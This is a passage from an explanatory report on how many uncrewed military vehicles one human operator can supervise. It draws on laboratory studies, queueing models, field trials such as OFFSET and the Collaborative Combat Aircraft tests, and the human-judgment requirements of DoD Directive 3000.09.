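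Despite its good scores, the veto group destroyed more targets by mistake than the passive and active groups. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* describes these as friendly targets, while *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes them as targets that a chat message had removed from the plan. The experiment had only eight such errors, seven in the busier sessions, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Still, the errors show how a 30-second veto can fail, because the operator had to read the message, remember which aircraft it concerned and object before the countdown ended, often while replanning another aircraft's route.

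### Why scheduling advice made one group worse

The active group, which received the most advice, had the lowest scores in the busier sessions. Its software searched up to 15 minutes ahead for periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, highlighted them on the timeline, and suggested moving an attack to a different time.

The operator had to ask a simulated headquarters for permission to delay an attack. Headquarters almost always agreed if the request came 15 minutes ahead, and never if it came at the last moment. Each reply took five seconds, during which the operator could not make another such request. A delay that solved one conflict could also make the same aircraft late for its next targets and create a new conflict.

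Operators in this group fixated on perfecting the schedule and did not notice aircraft that needed immediate help. The software's forecasts were fairly reliable for the next five minutes and much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display did not show this difference. Under pressure, the operators treated all the forecasts as equally likely. The manual group, which had no forecasts, mostly dealt with immediate problems and did better.

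This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ruff and colleagues described earlier, in which an approval design did better than both manual control and a veto. In the later experiment, the active level was closest to an approval design, but its advice was about the operator's future workload, and following it created extra work. The result is therefore weak evidence against approval designs in general.

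Overloaded operators also differed in how they coped. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. That operator eventually sent two aircraft home, but by then much of the mission had failed. Results from only two people are limited, but they suggest that an operator should be able to park a vehicle safely or hand it to someone else before the workload becomes unmanageable.

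The experiment cannot reliably rank the four levels of automation because each group had only three people, so one unusual participant could skew a group's results. Unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly across the four levels overall (*p* = 0.144). In the busier sessions, it was longer with advice than with the veto, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). The explanation for the active group's poor results is plausible because the researchers could see what the operators were doing, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

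The comparison between quieter and busier sessions is more reliable, because all 12 people did both. Total unnoticed waiting time was longer in the busier sessions (*p* = 0.001). But those sessions also had almost twice as many unexpected events, so the total could have grown even if each wait had stayed the same length.

### How workload and boredom affect attention

*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) provides better evidence that busy people notice problems later. In a simulation, 74 participants supervised a mixed fleet, and the study measured workload as the share of time each operator was busy. Busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because of lapses in attention. Adding this relationship to a computer model of the operator helped it reproduce the results more accurately and make better predictions for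 other fleets.

Each extra vehicle can lengthen the wait because it adds requests to the queue and because the added workload makes the operator slower to notice problems in the whole fleet. A queueing model that assumes the operator notices problems instantly will underestimate the wait, especially for large fleets.

Operators can also lose situation awareness when they have too little to do, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to boredom and complacency. People who supervised several vehicles through a long, quiet simulated mission became less attentive as the hours passed, and those who stayed focused performed better. This is only indirect evidence about response times, but an operator who is looking at something else will probably notice a request later. The 2008 experiment could not test this because its sessions lasted only half an hour and kept everyone busy.

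A planner who looks only at average workload can miss both problems. Suppose an operator is busy 10 percent of the time for 50 minutes and then 95 percent of the time for 10 minutes. The operator may be bored when the busy period starts, and a queue will then build up quickly, even though the average workload for the hour is only 24 percent.

### Telling the operator which vehicle to help

Operators often misjudge how many vehicles they can handle. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect as many of 22 objects as they could from a maze-like building and get out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

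In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), average scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. Leaving two robots unused would have avoided the drop, but only three operators did this. Operators also overestimated how much they could finish in the time left. Toward the end they sent too many robots into the building, and in the last minute they had to rush to get them out.

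Crandall and colleagues then built a computer model of the task to work out which robots the operator should help first in each minute. The model predicted that, with eight robots, following this order would raise the score by almost three points. Twelve other people tested three versions of the display. One left the choice of robot to the operator, one highlighted the robots the model recommended, and one selected a robot automatically whenever the operator clicked "Next".

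Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions. With automatic selection, people reported a lower workload, but each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than when they chose for themselves, partly because they sometimes had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not chosen. Eight of the 12 liked automatic selection least, and eight preferred the highlighted suggestions. With suggestions, their choices matched the model's only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without suggestions and 30 percent for random choices.

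With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also showed how easily a model of the operator can go wrong. A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut one task from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the model's predictions inaccurate. Conditions would change far more on a battlefield, so software should probably suggest an order for the tasks and let the operator overrule it.

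An automated assistant for people supervising several small drones at wildfires also made no significant difference to performance, workload or situation awareness, though participants seemed to prefer having it.

Software that sends fewer requests may help more than software that sorts them. In the 2026 experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a learned rule cut a robot's alerts by 37 percent. If the same reduction applied to all the work of an operator who was busy 90 percent of the time, utilization would fall to 57 percent, and the mean queue wait would fall from 9 times the length of an answer to 1.3 times. That experiment used a single robot, so nobody has yet shown this gain with a fleet. The remaining requests might also take longer to answer if the software handled the easy ones.

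### Comparing ways to shorten the wait

Designers can rank requests, group them, let them expire, or share them among operators. The table applies the simple queueing model to an operator who is busy 90 percent of the time and needs 30 seconds per answer on average.

| Change | Wait before an operator starts |
|---|---|
| None | 270 seconds on average |
| Urgent requests go first (two in every nine are urgent) | 34 seconds if urgent, 338 if not |
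| Grouping removes a third of the requests | 45 seconds on average |
| Requests expire after 60 seconds | Under 60 seconds for 78% of requests; 22% expire |
| Two equally busy operators share their requests | 128 seconds on average |
| An extra operator joins to share the work | 8 seconds on average |

Ranking requests helps when their deadlines differ. Suppose three requests arrive almost together: a route question that takes 60 seconds to answer and can wait 10 minutes, an identification that takes 20 seconds and is useless after 45, and a fault that takes 30 seconds and needs an answer within two minutes. If the operator takes them in that order, the identification is finished after 80 seconds, which is too late. If the operator takes them in order of deadline, all three are on time.

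Ranking does not reduce the operator's work, so any time saved on urgent requests is added to the wait for others. During a long busy period, some routine requests might never get an answer unless they move up the list as they age. Ranking also fails if every vehicle marks its own requests as urgent. The ranking software therefore needs a common standard for the whole fleet, based on how soon each answer loses its value and how much harm a late answer would do.

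**Grouping** similar requests reduces the operator's work. If six trucks in a convoy reach the same blocked road, one question can cover all of them. A person can also give goals to a whole group of vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a U.S. defense research program that studied this approach with one person supervising 100 ground and air robots. But a wrong answer to a grouped request affects every vehicle in the group. Grouping is a poor choice for permission to fire at separate targets, because a single "yes" saves time only if the operator looks less carefully at each one.

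**Expiry**, the automatic deletion of old requests, raises the share of requests that reach the operator within a minute from 26 to 78 percent in the example. Without it, the operator would spend much of the time answering questions that were already out of date. For the 22 percent that still don't arrive in time, the vehicle has to use its fallback action. Much of the benefit disappears if vehicles resend their expired requests. In a veto design, expiry would reduce the operator's workload only by letting actions go ahead unreviewed.

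Operators can shorten waits by sharing work, because one is often free while another has a queue. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci expect that large, urgent missions such as disaster relief will need several operators, each with several vehicles, to work together. But an operator who takes over an unfamiliar vehicle needs time to understand its situation. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz used this time, along with the time needed to intervene, to judge whether one person could control several semi-autonomous ground vehicles.

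Even a small delay of this kind can cancel the benefit of sharing when operators are nearly overloaded. If sharing adds 1.6 seconds to each answer, as automatic selection did in the robot experiment, the mean wait for two operators who are each busy 90 percent of the time rises from 128 seconds to 280, slightly longer than with separate queues. If they are each busy only 70 percent of the time, the same delay raises the mean wait from 29 seconds to 38, still far below the 70 seconds with separate queues. Sharing is therefore most useful among operators who have some time to spare.

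Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 32 who shared the work in pairs. All the participants used simulated robots to search for bombs inside buildings, and some also had robots that cleared mines outdoors. In the harder version, with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone and reported less mental effort. Each member of a pair also controlled over 35 percent fewer robots at a time.

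The second person added little to the main task, however. In the harder version, a pair found about 30 mines in 20 minutes, compared with 28 for one person. Whetten and colleagues explain that the easy mines near building entrances were found first, and the rest were scattered and hard to find. On this task, an extra operator would help a commander who wants quick answers more than one who wants more mines cleared.

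Pairs of operators did better at finding mines when one member concentrated on the mine-clearing robots, with a correlation of 0.89. There was no such link for bombs. This suggests that a team could sometimes divide requests by type, with one operator handling routes and another identifying objects. But a burst of one type would then overload one operator while the other sat idle.

The robots in this experiment followed whichever command arrived last, so two operators could unknowingly overrule each other. When a team shares requests, its software needs to reserve each request for the operator who opens it and release it to someone else if that operator doesn't answer within a set time.

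## What field exercises show about supervising several vehicles

Most experiments on operator overload used simulated vehicles, but the U.S. military has also tried directing real ones outdoors, in three main programs. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that take orders from the pilot of a crewed fighter. In OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, one person directed a large group of small drones and ground robots. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicles are ground vehicles that soldiers control from a modified armored vehicle.

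| Trial | Vehicles per operator | Decisions left to people | Communications | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | 1 | Tactical orders | Working link | Simulated |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft missile shots, July and November 2026 | 1 aircraft in each test | Weapon release | Working link | Live missile, digital target |
| Ghost Bat missile shot, Australia, 2025 | 1 | Identifying the target, permission to fire | Working link | Live missile, real target drone |
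| OFFSET final exercise, November 2021 | 81 to 93 real vehicles on the main test days, plus simulated ones | Which tactic to use, and where | Radio network with outages | Simulated |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle experiment, 2020 | 2 per control vehicle | Movement and firing | Radio with limited range | Some live fire |

The Ghost Bat shot, described earlier, is the only one of these tests from outside the United States.

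### One pilot and one drone

In early October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot directed a YFQ-44A Fury, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft made by Anduril, while both aircraft were in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out, flying the maneuvers and performing simulated combat tasks. During the summer, the drones had flown beside crewed fighters that did not control them.

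Earlier flights used a stand-in drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot commanded one with a tablet over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a later demonstration in which the pilot assigned tasks and the drone flew itself. The pilot told it to perform tactical maneuvers, change its waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat.

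The October 2026 flight involved a single drone, so it provides little evidence about supervising several. The pilot was also flying a fighter, which takes constant attention. Suppose flying the F-22 keeps the pilot busy half the time, each drone adds another 5 percent, and each task takes 10 seconds on average. The simple queueing formula from the previous section then gives a mean wait of 12 seconds with one drone, 19 seconds with three, and 90 seconds with eight. A pilot who finds one drone easy and three manageable could therefore still be unable to direct eight.

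Drones that coordinate among themselves might need fewer orders. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, flew several drones together and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. If a pilot can give one order to the whole formation, each extra drone adds less work than in the example.

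### Missile shots and Emerald Flag

Both types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft have fired a missile. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Fury did so in July and the YFQ-42A Vengeance, made by General Atomics, in November. Both shot at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The shots tested whether the aircraft can release a real missile safely, but they did not require anyone to identify a real object in the sky.

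In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. An operator cannot command an aircraft that has lost its link, so the Air Force can keep this promise during jamming only if the aircraft does not fire while disconnected.

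The next test is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two Vengeances and two Furies had flown about 1,785 miles there from Nevada by December 3. Emerald Flag will be their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The Air Force has not yet published results, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would provide only "limited details" afterward.

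Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing these aircraft for service, said in September that the exercise would be small. He wanted to learn whether pilots come to trust the drones, and to answer basic questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" With four drones in the air, a pilot can direct more than four only if the Air Force adds simulated ones.

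### Lt. Gen. Cropsey's warning

On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in real time. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that this remark was about operators in general. Cropsey then said that decisions about where to point the uncrewed jets and what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive. He added, "I think we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force has connected all its sensors.

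Cropsey's office buys the aircraft and oversees their testing, so he has good access to information and little reason to exaggerate the problem. But he was giving an expert's judgment, and he did not say how many drones a pilot was directing, how long the drones waited or how many mistakes the pilot made. We cannot tell from his remarks whether the limit is two drones or eight. Others have proposed three to eight drones per fighter, and it is not clear how many the Air Force currently expects one person to manage.

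The Air Force could test the warning by having the same pilots fly the same mission with one, two, four and eight drones, and recording request latency, errors and the pilots' workload each time. Much of this testing could happen in a simulator, where Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes before it puts people at risk.

### One commander and about 100 robots

OFFSET did measure workload in the field. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the program was intended for small infantry units in cities and held six field experiments of increasing difficulty. The last took place at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border, in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) is the most detailed account. It was written by Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to a team led by the company Raytheon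 BBN.

The robots had to search a mock town for information, use it to find a high-value target, and secure the target. The swarm commander sat in a building without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picked a play, much as a quarterback does, and could adjust it slightly. A play might be "survey this building". The software could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Drones went back for a new battery on their own.

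On the main test days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. Far fewer were active at any moment, because a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled many vehicles early. Two commanders shared the last shift, which had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones. Another OFFSET team also used the exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

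The commander also had help. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, other team members changed batteries and ran the computer that relayed the orders, and someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" disabled drones. An army that copied this arrangement would need fewer operators but still need a sizable crew.

### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They counted 60 or more as overload.

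| Period | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| November 16, during a visit by officials | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| November 16, after the visit | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| November 17, with network failures and high winds | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |

The overall share is low, but some stretches of overload were long. The longest on November 16 lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. An urgent request during that time might have waited a long time. The overall share includes four shifts held in a hotel conference room because of rain, with only simulated vehicles. Without those shifts, the share is almost the same, at 2.9 percent.

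The measurements have several weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from the average in a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress also raises heart rate, which probably made the commander seem physically busier than they were. There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Soldiers with a few days of training could be overloaded much more often.

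The commander rated the workload during the November 16 visit at 32 to 46 out of 100, below the algorithm's estimates of 51 to 59. The commander also reported very high stress. Either the stress inflated the algorithm's estimates, or the commander underestimated the workload, or both. The mismatch is a reason to be careful with pilots' and generals' impressions of workload, and also with a single physiological measure.

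Low workload doesn't prove good supervision, because a commander who hasn't noticed a stuck robot may feel relaxed while it waits. To find out whether the operator is keeping up, researchers need to measure how long each vehicle waits, as in the laboratory experiment with four strike aircraft.

### When the commander had to step in

Launching many vehicles at once often caused traffic jams, in which drones and ground robots blocked each other's paths. The vehicles first tried to clear the jam themselves. If they failed, the commander could stop a vehicle, call it home, or "nudge" it, which made a drone climb a little and plan a new route.

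Commanders usually gave the robots time to clear jams on their own. On November 16 visitors were watching, so the commander started clearing the jams within minutes. The overload estimates in the first five minutes came from this work and from sending out more vehicles. The commander kept giving new orders throughout the two-hour shift, some to seven drones together and others to between one and four ground robots. The commander was more active than the term "supervisory control" suggests.

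A separate DARPA competition in tunnels and caves also allowed each team one human supervisor. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), one team reports that it had planned for very little human involvement. At its first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found. The team then gave the supervisor more ways to step in. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the fleet got larger, but the team reports that small interface improvements reduced it.

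### Network failures without an enemy

The OFFSET robots communicated over LTE, the technology of 4G mobile phones. They needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so buildings regularly cut them off. The system was designed for a commander who would be near the fighting and have a reliable, fast link.

On November 17, with gusts of 28 miles per hour, the team planned to use 118 real vehicles. The network failed repeatedly during the first 90 minutes of a two-hour shift. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle and the computer that relayed the orders. About half an hour into the shift, they thought they had fixed the problem and tried to launch just two drones. The commander's software crashed, and after a restart it did not display the order. The commander repaired the display during the mission, and the algorithm registered an overload with two drones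 tasked.

An ordinary soldier could not have repaired the software. Two drones and a broken display overloaded an expert, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of workload when equipment fails.

### Two robots per control vehicle

The Army held its first large experiment with Robotic Combat Vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in July and August 2020. Roque (2020) reports that soldiers used two control vehicles, based on the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, to maneuver four robots built from M113 armored personnel carriers. That is two robots per control vehicle, but fewer per person if each control vehicle carried several operators. The robots performed typical cavalry tasks such as reconnaissance, and the trials included live fire.

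Overt Defense's *US Army Robotic Combat Vehicle Live Fire Successful* (2020) lists control range first among the issues that came up. In Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020), Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said the service had almost doubled the range between controller and robot. Both accounts can be true, because the range may still have been too short after this increase.

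Coffman spoke of the advantage of having a robot up to 2 kilometers ahead. An enemy vehicle moving at 30 km/h takes four minutes to cover that distance, so a commander whose robot spots it gains four minutes to decide what to do. If hills or buildings cut the control range to 500 meters, the commander gains only one minute. In April 2021, Army engineers in New Jersey tested better-protected radio links for remotely driven vehicles (U.S. Army, *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*, 2021).

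After soldiers gave feedback, the Army concluded that three technologies had to mature before robots could extend a unit's reach: a dependable control link, stabilized sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* adds that a crew of two could drive, shoot and communicate from a crewed fighting vehicle, but that technology had to reduce the mental burden during long operations.

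Autonomous movement matters most for how many vehicles one operator can supervise. A robot that needs constant steering has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to one, however good the radio is. Stabilized sensors would probably help operators identify objects faster, because a shaking picture is hard to read.

The Army also spent a month trying four lighter robots with a rifle platoon at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to Inside Defense, the robots were more valuable in defense than expected, possibly because a defending robot can stay in one place for a long time and needs less steering, though the Army may have had other advantages in mind.

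### Jamming, fatigue and ambiguous civilians

The network failures in OFFSET were accidents, whereas an enemy would cause them at the worst moment and try to prolong them. Jamming also makes many vehicles need help at the same time. Suppose 80 drones lose their assignments when the link fails, and the commander needs 30 seconds to reassign each one. The last drone would wait 40 minutes, far longer than its battery lasts. The commander would have to give orders to whole groups, or the drones would have to know what to do without new orders.

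In CODE, an earlier DARPA program, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials were deliberately run without communications or GPS, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing complex missions. But a complete loss of communications is in some ways an easier test than jamming that lets an occasional message through, because those messages can keep resetting an aircraft's lost-link timer. Under such jamming, the commander may also rely on a map that is minutes out of date.

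OFFSET participants did experience some fatigue. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and worked in an unheated tent. On November 16, one commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in about two hours. Yet shifts lasted at most three and a half hours, the commanders took turns, and they were not under fire. No workload estimate was low enough to count as underload, so the exercise also provides no evidence about boredom during a long, quiet watch.

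The biggest gap in these exercises is that they did not test how hard it can be to tell civilians from combatants. In OFFSET, printed tags resembling QR codes stood in for people and objects. A robot's camera read the tag, and a lookup table identified it as, for example, a hostile or a noncombatant. A robot could miss a tag, but once it had read one, the identification was not in doubt. Nobody in the mock town carried a shovel that looked like a rifle, tried to surrender, or drove a civilian truck full of soldiers. In the Air Force's missile tests, the digital targets could not be civilians.

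Results from OFFSET support having one person direct many unarmed scouts, but provide little evidence about one person approving attacks by many armed vehicles. An armed force could test the second case with actors whose roles only the referees know. The commander would supervise a full fleet while some vehicles sent requests about people whose status was unclear, and the referees would record how long each answer took and whether it was right.

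### Why officials test in stages

Officials reply that a first exercise is not meant to resemble a war. AFCEA reports that Coffman called the 2020 experiment "100 percent successful" because the Army had learned from it, while admitting that some of the technology had not worked. Almost any experiment would succeed by that standard, so his statement is not evidence that the robots were ready, and he did not claim that they were. The Army did plan a stricter test. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* describes a planned second phase with three platoons of robots, a third-party evaluation, and a decision afterward on whether to continue testing.

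Safety is one good reason to test in steps. Before a Collaborative Combat Aircraft fired a missile for the first time, the Air Force flew the aircraft with inert weapons and checked in simulation that it carried out operators' commands precisely. Testing one thing at a time also makes failures easier to explain. On November 17, the OFFSET team faced wind, network failures and software crashes together, and the first part of the shift showed little about how many vehicles a person can supervise.

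The Air Force also wants operators to try the aircraft early, so that their experience can shape tactics before the designs are final. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise for this purpose at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where members of the unit flew the YFQ-44A alongside the regular test wing.

These arguments justify starting with easy conditions only if the harder tests take place before anyone relies on the results. The Air Force ordered both types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production in June 2026, four months before an F-22 pilot first directed one in flight. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032. It can buy the aircraft before deciding how many each pilot will direct, and could begin with one or two per pilot while it improves the software.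 But if its plans for pilots and crewed fighters assume a higher ratio, and it later finds that pilots can manage only two, it would have more drones than it can direct.

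## What military rules require of the human decision

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not limit how many armed drones one pilot may direct. Whether a pilot with eight drones or an operator with a 30-second veto can exercise such judgment depends on how the armed forces interpret that phrase. The directive binds only the U.S. military. Other governments, the Red Cross and campaigners disagree about how close to an attack the human decision has to come.

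### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" levels of judgment, but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

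The clause covers both commanders and operators without specifying which of them must judge a particular target. A commander might do it hours ahead by approving a mission, or an operator at the last moment by looking at a screen. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, confirms that it intentionally omits a human-in-the-loop requirement.

The directive also requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An operator who approved targets without looking at them could therefore break the directive even if the weapon complied with it.

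### The duty to stop or ask

The clause closest to an operator request is the one mentioned earlier. It requires a weapon to break off or obtain more operator input if it cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, or to other limits on the engagement.

This works like an approval design, because the weapon has to stop if nobody answers. Suppose a commander gives a drone 15 minutes to destroy a particular rocket launcher inside a square 2 kilometers wide. If the drone has not attacked by then, it has to ask for more time or break off. If an enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off.

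But the directive does not require narrow limits, so the clause is only as strict as the limits the commander sets. If the commander allowed two hours and a square 50 kilometers wide, the drone would not need to send the operator a request after 15 minutes.

The directive also accepts some risk that a weapon will overstep its limits. Testing, training and tactics must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon behaves as intended. Unintended engagements should be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive explains does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. Its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications, so developers must account for a broken link.

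### Interface and training rules

The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. In a veto design, the screen should therefore make clear that the weapon will fire if the operator does nothing. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

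None of this requires a developer to show how old a picture is, how many requests are waiting or when an approval expires. A developer could still interpret "system status" to include all three, and a tester could insist on that interpretation.

The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The Patriot crews of 2003 were taught little about false alarms, so their training would not have met this rule. The directive does not set a number of training hours or require exercises in which the machine is wrong.

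Testing has to cover adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". None of the American field trials described earlier tested an armed vehicle with its link jammed. Early trials do not have to meet this standard, but a weapon must meet it before entering service.

### Which weapons skip senior review

Senior Pentagon officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second.

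| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode that anyone intends to use | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by equipment such as missiles | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a deployed unmanned vehicle against equipment | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment | No |
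| Any other autonomous weapon, including one with both kinds of mode | Yes |
| An approved weapon after a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures expected against it | Yes, again |

The weapons that depend most on operator requests are semi-autonomous, so they do not go through the senior review. They still need testing and a legal review, but the service developing the weapon is mainly responsible for making sure its operators can exercise judgment. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that its interface, tactics and training have been shown to let operators exercise that judgment.

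A drone like the Altius, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, would be exempt from the review if the military intended to use it only with an operator choosing the targets. Regional commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its exempt category without approval, so a U.S. commander could not let such a drone choose its own targets just by changing the unit's procedures.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often anyone has used the review or the waiver. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for "any particular weapon system".

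### No limit on response time or number of vehicles

The directive sets no maximum request latency and no maximum number of vehicles per operator. In the earlier example of one operator with 11 vehicles, requests waited more than two minutes on average. If those vehicles were armed, the arrangement would not violate any numerical limit in the directive, so an objector would have to argue that the operator could no longer exercise appropriate judgment.

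Numerical requirements may exist outside the directive. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the requirements for a particular weapon could include a response time. Publishing such figures would let outsiders compare them with the waiting times measured in experiments.

One definition does imply a time limit, because an operator-supervised weapon must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose such a weapon fires six seconds after it displays a target, and nobody can recall the shot. An operator who needs four seconds to notice the display and five to judge the target will be three seconds late. A weapon designed around that operator would not meet the definition and would lose its exemption from senior review. The definition concerns the design, so it is less clear whether it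 covers a case where the design allows enough time but the unit gives the operator too many weapons to watch.

The directive's classification of a weapon depends on who chooses the target, not on how long the operator has to veto. If the machine chooses, the weapon is autonomous even if the operator has ten minutes to object. A weapon with a five-second veto can be semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target and can veto only the moment of firing.

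### How the 2023 version differs from the first

The U.S. Department of Defense issued the original directive in November 2012 and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. The 2023 revision changed several provisions that matter for operator requests.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End it or "obtain" operator input |
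| Degraded or lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No such sentence |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending staffed bases and crewed platforms | Also those defending unmanned vehicles |
| Waiver of the senior review | Could not cover the legal review | Does not mention this exception |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the rule stricter. The 2023 wording requires a weapon to receive an answer to its request, whereas under the 2012 wording, sending the request was arguably enough, even if no answer came.

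The missing exception in the waiver clause probably matters little, because another paragraph of the 2023 directive requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies such a weapon.

Only one sentence in the 2012 directive stated what a weapon must not do when communications fail. It required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms so that, if the link was degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The official 2023 text does not contain this sentence or a direct replacement.

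The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon preserves much of the old rule, since it applies whether or not the link works. A drone intended to choose a new target when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and, outside the exempt defensive uses, needs senior approval. The result was similar under the 2012 directive, which allowed weapons outside its ordinary rules if the same kind of senior review approved them.

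The deletion leaves two gaps. First, the old sentence required designers to prevent the weapon from selecting new targets, while the definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to attack. A tracker that often jumps from one truck to another by accident fits the definition more easily than it met the old requirement, although the general rules on testing and unintended engagements still apply to it.

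The other gap concerns defensive weapons on unmanned vehicles, which the 2023 version newly exempts from senior review. Suppose a supply truck carries a gun that shoots down attack drones under an operator's supervision. If an enemy jams the truck's link, the operator can no longer supervise the gun. The directive does not specify whether the gun should then stop firing. Stopping would leave the truck defenseless just as an attack begins, but continuing could endanger a passing friendly drone.

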